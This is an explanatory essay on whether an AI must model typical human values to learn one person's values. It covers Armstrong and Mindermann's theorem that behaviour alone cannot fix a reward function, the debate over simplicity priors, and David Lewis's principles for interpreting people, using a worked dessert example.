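# Does an AI need a model of typical human values before it can learn one person's values?

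## What would it mean to model typical human values first?

Value learning is the branch of AI safety research that tries to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence, chiefly their actions, so that programmers need not specify the goal by hand. Researchers turned to it because hand-written goals tend to go wrong, since even a small mistake can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. But people misjudge, forget, give in to temptation and change their minds, so their actions don't always show what they want. To tell which actions do, an AI must assume something about people before it looks at any one of them. Researchers disagree about how much it must assume, and about whether the assumptions amount to a model of the typical human mind.

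On 30 March 2018, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* on LessWrong. He wanted a procedure by which an AI could take one person's inconsistent preferences and extract a consistent reward function, a numerical statement of what that person values. A commenter on the post asked him to imagine "simple John", who has no values. A random generator makes John sleep, collect flowers or kill cats, and neither John nor anyone else knows this. The commenter asked whether an outside observer would notice that John values nothing, or would build a model of his values anyway, as people see patterns in noise. The commenter added that much real behaviour may be like John's, either random or as automatic as a reflex.

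Armstrong replied that nobody can say anything about the values of an irrational agent without making assumptions. In practice these would be the assumptions most people share, so the AI would project human properties onto John, have trouble interpreting him, and probably settle on something like "crazy basic human". The commenter asked whether the AI must therefore have "a model of human mind and its typical values" before it learns John's. Armstrong's answer sounds like a yes, but he described a different model, "a model of how humans distinguish preferences from irrationality".

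An AI could know what people usually value without knowing how people tell a value from a mistake, or the reverse. Some vocabulary and a small calculation make the difference easier to see.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A reward function gives each state of the world, or each action, a score. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, and it may include chance, such as choosing dessert with probability 0.7. Watching someone's behaviour, for however long, reveals only their policy. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward function into the policy. An ideal planner always chooses the option with the highest score, whereas human planning is affected by tiredness, neglect of the future and a tendency to order whatever is at the top of the menu.

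In their survey *What AI safety researchers have written about the nature of human values* (2019), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger describe how Armstrong models a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner, R is the reward function, and p(R) is the policy. Any pair that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of it. If two different pairs produce the same policy, p(R) = p′(R′), no behaviour can distinguish them.

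Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. To do this, it needs a specification of the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the researcher Sezener's complaint that most such methods assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so, and that the reward function never changes. Sezener thought these assumptions were reasonable for learning how to grasp an object but unrealistic for learning high-level human values.

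Boltzmann rationality is the usual way to relax the assumption that people always choose the best option. It assumes instead that they choose better options more often. If option a has value R(a), the probability of choosing it is exp(βR(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows the person picks the best one more reliably.

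### Dessert on seven nights out of ten

Suppose a person eats dessert on 7 nights out of 10. Let skipping dessert have a score of 0 and eating it a score of v. Under Boltzmann rationality with the scale set to 1, the odds of eating dessert are exp(v) to 1. The observed odds are 0.7 to 0.3, so v = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Since v is positive, the person wants dessert, and an assistant that does the shopping should buy some.

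The same ten nights lead to a different estimate of v if we change one assumption about people. Suppose that typical people feel a temptation worth 1.5 on the same scale when a dessert is in front of them, and that they do not endorse it, so it affects what they do but is not part of what they value. The odds of dessert become exp(v + 1.5) to 1, and v = 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. On this reading, the person would rather not eat dessert but gives in on most nights. Without the temptation, they would eat it on about 34 nights in a hundred. The assistant should therefore leave dessert off the list.

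Neither calculation contains an error. The sign of the value inferred for dessert depends on the model of people, and any unendorsed temptation larger than 0.85 makes it negative. The distortion could also raise the inferred value, to 1.85 if people are held back from dessert by a guilt worth 1.0 that they don't endorse.

Whether watching for longer helps depends on which hypotheses the observer is trying to separate. A prior is the probability an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the observer wants to tell a person who likes dessert (v = 0.85) from a person who is indifferent to it (v = 0), and neither is tempted. Seven desserts in ten nights are about 2.3 times as probable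 for the liker, so an observer who began at even odds ends at 2.3 to 1. Watching for longer helps in this case, since 70 desserts in 100 nights would bring the odds above 3,700 to 1.

The liker and the tempted person whose v is −0.65 both eat dessert with probability 0.7 every night. Any given record is therefore as probable for one as for the other, so the observer's odds never change. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of temptation will still be at 4 to 1 after ten thousand nights. Telling the two apart requires something from outside the record of dinners. Armstrong has a theorem on how general this problem is.

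### Three things a model of people could be

"A model of human mind and its typical values" could mean a prior over what people value. Most people like sweet food, want their friends to think well of them and do not want cats killed. An AI that knew this would start with reasonable guesses about each new person's values and would need less evidence to learn them. Sarma and Hay similarly write that a system using inverse reinforcement learning must begin with "some very rough or approximate initial assumptions" about the values it is trying to learn.

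The phrase could also mean a model of how people choose, including how attention, habit, mood and the layout of the options affect their actions. This is ordinary predictive psychology, and experiments can test it. Combined with the prior over values, it forms a population prior, a probability distribution over people's values and planners that the AI holds before it meets a particular person.

Neither of these by itself supplies a standard for calling something an error, and even a very good model of choice would not include one. In the dessert case, suppose an experimenter hides the desserts until the person asks for one, and consumption falls from 70 nights in a hundred to 34. A good model of choice predicts the fall, but two people who both accept the result can still disagree about what the person values. One holds that the sight of dessert tempts people into eating what they do not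 want, which puts the value of dessert at −0.65. The other holds that people forget how much they enjoy dessert until they see it, so the mistake happens on the nights when it is out of sight, which puts the value at 0.85. They agree about the person's policy in both conditions and would agree about the next experiment too. They differ in their normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

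Armstrong's answer requires the standard of error and some model of choice, which identifies the parts of a mind that the standard sorts. It does not obviously require a prior over typical values. An AI that could reliably tell a craving from a preference might start with no assumption about whether people like sweets and find out. The prior would still help with a sample as small as ten nights, because most people are alike in most things, but it is not a precondition.

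Armstrong's example in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* relies on the standard at an early step. A person likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. The AI gives each of these values a weight, from 0 to 100, for how far the person accepts it, and an endorsement, from −1 to 1, for how far that value supports or opposes a given reward. It multiplies each weight by the endorsement and adds the results to get a single reward function. Finding the weights is harder than computing the sum, but Armstrong says that the AI can easily find both to be above zero "given the right normative assumptions". It can see that the person sometimes eats bacon, but also that they are sad about gaining weight, feel ashamed of their lack of discipline, and take steps in advance to keep bacon out of reach.

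The shame is evidence of a value only if shame reflects what a person cares about. It might equally be a distortion, like the guilt worth 1.0 in the dessert case. Armstrong describes a similar possibility, in which a person committed to seeing themselves as disciplined finds slimming unpleasant, soon gives up, and changes the story to one of living with their own foibles. An AI that foresaw this would expect the weight on slimness to fall. So an AI could treat the same shame as evidence for or against the diet, depending on an assumption it already held.

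### Where the standard might come from

Armstrong has proposed several candidates for such an assumption. One is that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. If the dessert eater regrets it most mornings, that rules out many decompositions in which dessert was what they wanted. Another is to define a person's reward as the one they model themselves as having. Turchin and Denkenberger object to both. Someone might regret every choice they ever made, in which case their regret would be no evidence of their preferences, and most people are far from having a complete model of their own values. These are fair objections to using either rule alone, but they also rely on a further standard of error for judging when regret and self-knowledge go wrong.

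The same issue arises in the discussion under Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). A commenter suggested that an AI first learn how people want their lives to go, for instance that they want a safe and supportive place to think, and then learn the rest of their values only from lives that went that way. Shah pointed out that this contains a "mistake model", in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most but could still be misspecified, meaning false of the people in question, in which case more data might not correct it. For example, people may say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life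 to go.

One way out is to drop the distinction between preferences and choices, as the commenter who invented John tried to do later in the same 2018 thread. He proposed defining a preference as a probability distribution over expected choices, such as 70 per cent coffee and 30 per cent tea at breakfast. Learning preferences would then mean predicting choices, with no need to divide the mind into constant preferences and noise. Armstrong rejected this because people are not fully rational in everything they do. He saw preferences as rankings of possible worlds, and the challenge as inferring them from behaviour that does not match them. The commenter was unpersuaded and replied that one could equally say every human being is six feet tall, plus or minus some noise, which may be a useful description but has obvious limits.

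The commenter has a point about definitions, but how much it matters depends on what the AI is for. Shah separates imitation, which at best matches human performance, from what he calls ambitious value learning, which aims at a utility function that an AI could pursue more capably than people can. An imitator needs only the person's policy, so it could serve dessert on seven nights out of ten without determining whether the person was pleased. An AI that is supposed to do better than the person also needs a standard for what counts as an error. Armstrong made this point in the thread, saying that he wanted something to give an AI as a goal and that it did not really matter to him whether the process was called defining preferences or extrapolating them.

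He was hopeful because people already agree on much of the standard. Almost everyone, he wrote, regards anchoring (the pull that an arbitrary number exerts on a later estimate) as a bias and not a preference. Almost everyone also agrees that people are less rational when drunk, and people tend to agree on the exception, that drink can suppress other irrationalities such as social phobia. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* he had earlier asked how people can be so certain that anchoring is a bias and not an odd reward function, and whether an AI could be made to assume the same.

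So "typical" does enter Armstrong's answer, though not where the commenter put it. The AI needs to know how people typically interpret one another, which it could know without knowing what they typically want. How far people's interpretations agree is an empirical question, and anchoring is about the easiest case for agreement. A footnote in *Is my result wrong?* cites a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character and Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. An observer with the first habit who sees seven desserts infers a sweet tooth, while one with the second wonders who else was at the table. Armstrong considers such differences small compared with those between humans and the truly alien minds that could exist. That is surely right, but they may still be large enough to change the sign of a number like 0.85.

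The alien case also bears on the word "before" in the commenter's question. In a later Alignment Forum exchange, collected under *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong argued that a well-meaning helper called Alice could not help a sufficiently alien being without an alien theory of mind, meaning an ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to that kind of creature. Otherwise she would only be projecting human assumptions onto what it did and said. Shah agreed, but thought that acquiring this theory of mind would be her first job and that she should act very conservatively until she had finished. He said he would be surprised if a very intelligent Alice could not learn it, even though he knew of Armstrong's theorem, which seems to imply that she could not learn it from behaviour alone.

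## Can a person's values be read from behaviour alone?

The person who likes dessert and the person who gives in to it behaved alike because the numbers happened to cancel, but the problem doesn't depend on that coincidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, even a perfect record of a person's behaviour rules out no reward function. They also asked whether a preference for simple explanations would solve the problem, and most of the debate since the NeurIPS machine-learning conference published the paper in 2018 has been about that question.

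### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person who moves between states and in each one picks an action from a finite list. The person's policy π is deterministic, the reward function R gives every combination of state and action a score between −1 and 1, and the planner p may be any function from reward functions to policies. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. This is more than any real observer could have. Further observation would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

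Their first theorem has two parts. First, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every input proves this. Second, for any planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π. This follows from the definition of "can produce". They rightly call both proofs trivial, but the theorem shows that the policy places no restriction on the reward function and hardly any on the planner, which only has to be able to produce π.

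Suppose the dessert eater always eats dessert when it is on the table and always goes without when it is in the cupboard. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. If each of the four combinations of state and action scores −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 to the power of 81 planners, or about 6 × 10^48. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners produce the observed policy. The same number of planners therefore produce this behaviour from a reward function that puts dessert above everything as from one that puts it below everything.

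An observer who wants to update beliefs about R after seeing π needs the likelihood P(π | R), the probability of the policy given the reward function. It is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The first factor is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is therefore the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into π, and it can't be calculated without the probabilities P(p). If the observer spreads P(p) evenly over all the planners, the likelihood is 1/4 for every reward function, so the observer's beliefs about the reward function don't change.

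Now suppose the observer thinks only two planners are possible. The tempted planner, with prior probability 0.8, eats whatever is on the table and otherwise does what is best. The forgetful planner, with prior probability 0.2, never thinks of food in the cupboard and otherwise does what is best. The tempted planner produces the observed policy only if the person would rather skip dessert, and the forgetful planner only if the person would rather eat it. An observer who began undecided about dessert now believes, at odds of 4 to 1, that the person would rather skip it, and those odds come entirely from the prior over planners, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

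Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward function changes neither the best policy nor the person's ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also lead to the same actions in one environment but different actions in another, in which case an observer can distinguish them by watching the person in more environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one of them in economics, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. In both fields, many reward functions can account for the same behaviour even though researchers assume that people choose rationally.

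Such work can still succeed. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that researchers estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The inference depends on the assumption about the planner, which is a good one for driving because most drivers presumably take roughly the roads they want to take. When the planner is unknown, observing the person in more environments does not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in all of them.

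### What the ambiguity can cost

None of this would matter much if an AI could find a way of acting that did tolerably well under every reward function. Regret measures how far it falls short: the regret of a policy under R is the value of the best policy under R minus the value of the policy in question. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for AI systems with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the AI follows,

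max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, for any policy there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π′ has that regret under reward function R′. Under R′, π′ therefore scores M below the best policy, and the AI's policy scores somewhere between the two. If the AI's policy scores at least M/2 below the best, its regret under R′ is at least M/2. Otherwise, it scores at least M/2 above π′. If the true reward function is then −R′, which reverses the sign of every score, the AI's policy scores at least M/2 below π′, so its regret is again at least M/2.

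Suppose an assistant decides whether to serve dessert on each of two evenings, and there are two people it might be serving. The first values an evening with dessert at 1 and an evening without it at −1, and the second has the opposite values. If the assistant serves dessert on both evenings to the second person, it earns −2 when it could have earned 2, a regret of 4. If it serves dessert on only one evening, it earns 0 with either person, a regret of 2, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret. This hedge works because the assistant knows the only two possibilities. If every reward function is possible, the person may want dessert only on the evening when the assistant didn't serve it, and the regret is 4 again.

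### Three decompositions nobody would choose

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection that most of those 10^48 planners are absurd. They construct three of the most absurd decompositions to ask what would exclude them. The table lists these three for the dessert eater, below the two sensible readings. All five produce the same policy of eating dessert when it is on the table and skipping it when it is in the cupboard.

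| Decomposition | What the planner does | Eat, on table | Skip, on table | Eat, in cupboard | Skip, in cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | eats what is on the table, otherwise picks the best | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgetful | ignores the cupboard, otherwise picks the best | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | picks the highest immediate score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
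| Anti-greedy | picks the lowest immediate score | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing and follows the policy mechanically. With the greedy planner, the person is perfectly rational, because their only wish is to do what they do. With the anti-greedy planner, the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

An AI would behave very differently depending on which of these reward functions it adopted. Under the tempted reading, it would stop buying dessert, and under the forgetful one, it would move the dessert out of the cupboard. Under the zero reward function, it could do anything to the person without counting it as a loss. Under the greedy reward function, it would treat the present routine as perfect and protect it. Under the anti-greedy one, it would try to reverse the routine, so that the person refused dessert at the table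 and fetched it from the cupboard.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

An observer can usually get around theorems of this sort by preferring simple hypotheses. Past sunrises don't guarantee the next one, but we have reason to expect it because "the sun rises every day" is simpler than "the sun rises every day until Thursday". But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd decompositions are among the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing.

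The simplest decomposition of a policy π into a planner and a reward function, whatever it is, can be turned into three others by adding a few instructions to its program. In each case, the program first applies the planner to the reward function to produce π. For the indifferent decomposition, it then builds a planner that returns π for every input and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy decomposition, it builds a reward function that gives 1 for following π and 0 for anything else, then attaches a planner that searches for the highest reward, which is a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-greedy decomposition reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward function. If the longest of these three sets of added instructions is c bits, all three decompositions are within c bits of the simplest one.

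Reversing signs also works on sensible decompositions. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. One short instruction converts (p, R) into (−p, −R) and back again, so their complexities differ by at most c. The reversed version of the tempted eater gives eating a score of 0 and skipping a score of −1. This person wants dessert and eats it when it is on the table, but chooses the worst available option, skipping it, whenever it is in the cupboard. Nobody would believe this account, but it is hardly any longer to write down than the original.

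The proof depends on the choice of programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible decomposition while every other decomposition needed an enormous program, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such cases. This is a real gap in the formal result, but it offers little help in getting around it, because anyone designing such a language would already need to know the sensible decomposition.

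Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, and the indifferent decomposition still does well because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two do well if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward function. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the indifferent decomposition, while penalising it only in the planner favours the other two. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then apply the indifferent decomposition in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

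Shah ran into the same difficulty in experiments he described to Filan (2020). He and three colleagues fitted a planner and a reward function together to the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds. They used a single neural network as the planner for all the environments, which worked as a rough simplicity prior because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Without any further assumption, the planner and reward function together learned to reproduce the behaviour, but an agent that then optimised the learned reward function scored about zero on average, the same as it would have with a random reward function.

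### The step without a proof

Nothing so far shows that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the absurd ones, and it might be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complex. They could hardly prove this, because by "sensible" they mean in agreement with human judgements about rationality, and formally defining that would come close to solving the whole problem.

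Their case for it starts with how much a sensible decomposition must contain. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. Besides including this anchoring effect, the planner must specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects this particular person.

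They also argue that even a full description of behaviour leaves many questions of interpretation open. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break the standard rules of expected utility. Their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone who separates a person's behaviour into values and reasoning must decide which choice was rational. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, but economists who infer preferences directly from choices have to assume rationality, and the philosophers' alternatives remain vague and disputed.

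The conjecture met more criticism in peer review than the theorems did. In NeurIPS's public reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that the draft relied on a strong and unjustified assumption that human biases are complex even to someone who knows the policy. The reviewer thought the claim was probably true, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply. The reviewer also saw little novelty in the regret result, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, and considered the part about simplicity the main contribution.

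### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong that the same reasoning would show that a preference for simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the events of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Someone could instead propose empty initial conditions and a law that E happens, or initial conditions that already contain all of E and a law that does nothing. Either description is only slightly longer than a description of E. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing.

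He had also found a gap in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Every absurd decomposition contains the policy π, and a program has to generate π somehow. Suppose the shortest way to do that is to write down the person's actual planner and actual reward function and apply one to the other. Then each absurd decomposition contains the sensible one plus some extra code, and a search that begins with the shortest programs finds the sensible one first. Nothing they proved conflicts with this. The complexity of the sensible decomposition doesn't help their argument either, if every other way of generating human behaviour is at least as complicated.

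He seems to be right about the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions. A simplicity prior typically gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. Wrapping that added 20 bits would reduce it by a factor of about a million. A decomposition can therefore be within c bits of the simplest and still have far less weight.

Shah replied that there must be many decompositions about as simple as the correct one. If there are N of them, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is roughly 1 in N. Kokotajlo answered that most of the rivals would be the correct theory with a pointless twist added, which never makes a theory simpler. But reversing the signs isn't necessarily an added twist. In the greedy and anti-greedy rows of the table, one planner picks the highest score and the other the lowest, and one reward function has ones where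 the other has minus ones. A programmer could write either pair without starting from the other. Any difference in length is tiny, and which pair is shorter depends on the programming language.

Kokotajlo objected that one can do this to any theory, by reversing everything in it and reversing it back. That is true, but it is harmless in physics. If physicists swapped the names of positive and negative charge throughout, every prediction would stay the same. The predictions from (−p, −R) also stay the same, as long as the planner and the reward function are used together. In value learning, however, the AI replaces the person's biased planner with a better one and uses it to pursue the reward function, so the sign of that function determines whether the person gets what they want or the opposite. Armstrong similarly said that physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power would have finished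 their work, whereas an AI with a complete description of human behaviour would still have a decision to make.

### Do biases contain information that behaviour lacks?

Armstrong's main answer to Kokotajlo, which he gives briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour does. Even an AI that knew the whole human policy would therefore need extra information, supplied by normative assumptions, to deduce those preferences and biases.

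A decomposition determines a policy and, for every state, a bias, which is the amount by which the person's action falls short of what their own reward function recommends. In the indifferent and greedy decompositions the bias is zero everywhere, and in the anti-greedy one it is the same at every step. In a sensible decomposition the bias varies in a complicated way, so the program must contain enough to generate both the policy and the pattern of biases. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture. If one of them also unpacks to a second, complicated picture, it has to be larger, unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first.

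Kokotajlo replied, about that exception, that if the sensible decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the biases do follow easily from the policy, because one can find the shortest program and read them off. Anyone who says that the biases add information is therefore assuming that his hypothesis is false. Armstrong allowed that it might be true but wanted some support for it, and he took the long failure to find a simple route from behaviour to biases as evidence against it.

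The dessert eater shows what the missing information could be. The tempted eater makes a mistake at the table and the forgetful eater makes one at the cupboard, but they behave identically, so an observer needs one more bit of information to tell where the mistake lies. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help, because the two descriptions mirror each other and are about equally long. For a thousand such situations, the observer would need a thousand more bits if the mistakes fell at random, but only one if a single rule covered them all, such as "things in plain sight tempt people". The amount of missing information therefore depends on how regular human error is, which the information argument does not quantify.

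A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that information was in short supply, since human behaviour contains a great deal of it. The reply was that the hypothesis "people are always fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases.

People's own words can't reveal their values without further assumptions, because speaking is also an action. Another commenter suggested that the observer should fit everything it has perceived, including people saying that if they were more rational they would be exercising and not watching television. A greedy decomposition fits that remark by giving the person a score of 1 for making it. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that the same applies to psychology papers and novels, which an algorithm could treat as more behaviour to predict. To learn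 anything about values from them, it must first assume that people sometimes mean what they say.

### Is there a planner or a reward function to find?

All of these arguments treat a person as a planner combined with a reward function. Shah said he would be astonished if people's behaviour came from trying to maximise some reward in their heads. Another critic wrote that people don't fit the model, so it is no surprise that there is no best way to make them fit it.

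One commenter gave the example of a chess program that picks the move with the highest score. If the scores are reversed and the program picks the lowest instead, it becomes an anti-rational program that plays the same moves. If this second program then runs on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, the wires carry the same signals as they did for the first program. Whether the machine is rational or anti-rational therefore depends on how someone interprets those signals.

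This is a good objection to the idea that there is a true decomposition to discover, but it counts more heavily against Kokotajlo's hypothesis than against the theorem. His hypothesis requires the sensible pair of planner and reward function to be the shortest generator of human behaviour. But he expected the shortest generator to have many components, and people to disagree about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on, so he suspected that simplicity would not be enough. Armstrong accepted the objection's premise. He described the division into planner and reward function as a stance that an interpreter takes towards a person, which he took in order to satisfy that person's preferences. If so, which reward function is right depends partly on the interpreter's standard, which a record of behaviour does not contain.

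Describing people as having goals still captures something real about their behaviour. When two hockey teams change ends after the first period, an observer who has described what each side is trying to do needs to change only one line, while an observer who has catalogued the players' movements has to start again. A commenter gave Armstrong this example as a reason to expect that an AI would find the concept of preference useful without any help. Armstrong doubted that the division that best compresses behaviour would match the one people draw between preferences and everything else. In the dessert case, "goes for sweet things in plain sight" may summarise someone's conduct very well, but it could describe either a craving or a value.

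The critic who thought the model a poor fit suggested teaching an AI "wants to take a walk" and "wants to be accepted" from labelled examples, without fitting a planner or a reward function. A new factory worker can learn in the same way what it means for a machine to be "flooping", an invented word, by watching an experienced colleague point out cases of it. The theorem does not rule out teaching an AI like this. But somebody has to decide whether to label the dessert eater at the table as an example of "wants", and that decision is a normative assumption.

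### How much an observer has to assume

The observer therefore needs some prior assumption, but the theorem does not set a minimum size for it. Armstrong thought two bits would rule out the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, but that others almost as bad would take their place. He expected that an observer who ruled those out too would end up having specified the sensible decomposition by hand.

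General assumptions about competence help more than this might suggest. In the experiments that Shah described to Filan, the learning worked reasonably well with either of two additions. In one version, the researchers gave the system the true reward functions for some of the tasks, so that it could learn the simulated person's biases there and apply what it learned to the remaining tasks. In the other, they started with an optimal planner and let it change only as much as it needed to fit the behaviour. The second version assumes that people are nearly rational and includes no list of biases.

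*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer under two such assumptions about someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying out genres. The first assumption is that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall compared with always choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by guessing at each step that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite. But no method can reliably recover how much the viewer likes the other genres, so someone whose favourite is thrillers may like comedy almost as much or detest it. The second assumption is that the viewer settles into Boltzmann rationality with a known β. The frequencies of their choices then reveal each genre's score, once the observer fixes the sum of the scores.

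Neither assumption includes any psychology or any information about what people typically like. An AI using either one would also misread the tempted eater, who keeps choosing dessert and never comes to choose what they value. Shah told Filan that when people make a systematic mistake, a Boltzmann model can only explain it by positing some reason why they wanted the result.

In 2020, Armstrong left open whether an observer could correct such errors with little effort. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled cases, such as "this instance of anchoring is a bias", are enough for an algorithm to use the psychology literature as evidence and work out the rest. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so many of the same brain processes that a few labels do not separate them. He argued that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight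 bias. In that scenario, an algorithm could learn every labelled example correctly and still misclassify unlabelled cases.

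## What do people assume when they read one another's values?

People can often tell what others want. A host who sees a guest glance at the pudding, hesitate and ask for coffee usually knows whether to offer the pudding again. If behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, the host must also be relying on assumptions about people. In the 1970s several philosophers tried to write such assumptions down, and psychologists have since tested some of them.

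### Karl and the theory of persons

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asks how far these physical facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He uses this thought experiment to ask what makes it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another, not to propose a way of getting to know people.

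This interpreter has far more information than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who knows only a policy. Lewis still thinks the interpreter needs constraints, and he takes them from what he calls our general theory of persons, a large collection of common-sense platitudes about how belief, desire, perception and action normally fit together. He excludes scientific discoveries because he thinks the platitudes define the words "belief" and "desire", so anyone using a different theory would be talking about something else. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has some set of beliefs and desires that roughly fits it.

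Lewis lists six principles, two of which bear directly on values. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In decision theory, this means that no other action open to him has a higher expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what we think he ought to. A crude version would give Karl our opinions and tastes, but Lewis prefers one that allows for Karl's different life. In that version, a single way of learning from experience should lead us to roughly our beliefs and Karl to roughly his. A single set of basic values should also roughly produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's given his. The match need only be rough because upbringing can also shape desires. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

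The other four principles concern language. Karl should normally try to speak the truth (Truthfulness), and his sentences should get their meanings from a finite and fairly simple set of rules (Generativity). His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say (Manifestation), and his attitudes should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours (Triangle). Lewis prefers to apply these principles late, after working out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, with speech treated like any other behaviour.

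The two principles about values work quite well on the five readings of the dessert eater, who eats dessert when it is on the table and goes without when it is in the cupboard. Rationalization excludes the anti-greedy reading, on which the person always does what they most dislike, but not the greedy reading, on which their only wish is to do whatever they do. In its decision-theoretic form, it does not even exclude the indifferent reading, because if everything has a value of zero, every action ties for best. Charity is needed to exclude these last two readings, because we all want something, and none of us has a dinner routine as our only basic value.

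That leaves the tempted eater and the forgetful one, and Rationalization favours the forgetful one. It is sensible to go without dessert if you want it but don't know there is any in the house, but not to eat it when you would rather skip it. Taken strictly, then, the principle implies that the assistant should buy dessert, only because ignorance is easier to reconcile with rationality than weakness of will is. Lewis lets desires vary with time, so he could also say that the tempted eater wants dessert only when it is in view. But anyone trying to help would still have to choose between serving that desire and serving the desire to skip dessert.

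Lewis expected some cases of this kind. He thought that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and several compromises do about equally well. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations might both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo and gives no argument for it. His view is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an observer who places no constraints on the planner.

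### Limits on what a person can want

Lewis's later work gives typical values a larger role. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott reconstructs the mature theory from papers and letters Lewis wrote over several decades. Its "principles of fit" connect beliefs and desires to their normal causes and effects. Lewis thought these principles alone left the content of a person's attitudes badly underdetermined, so he added "principles of humanity", which restrict what people can want. A basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. So would a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Elliott also stresses that Lewis required people to be only roughly rational, so the theory allows for people who give in to temptation.

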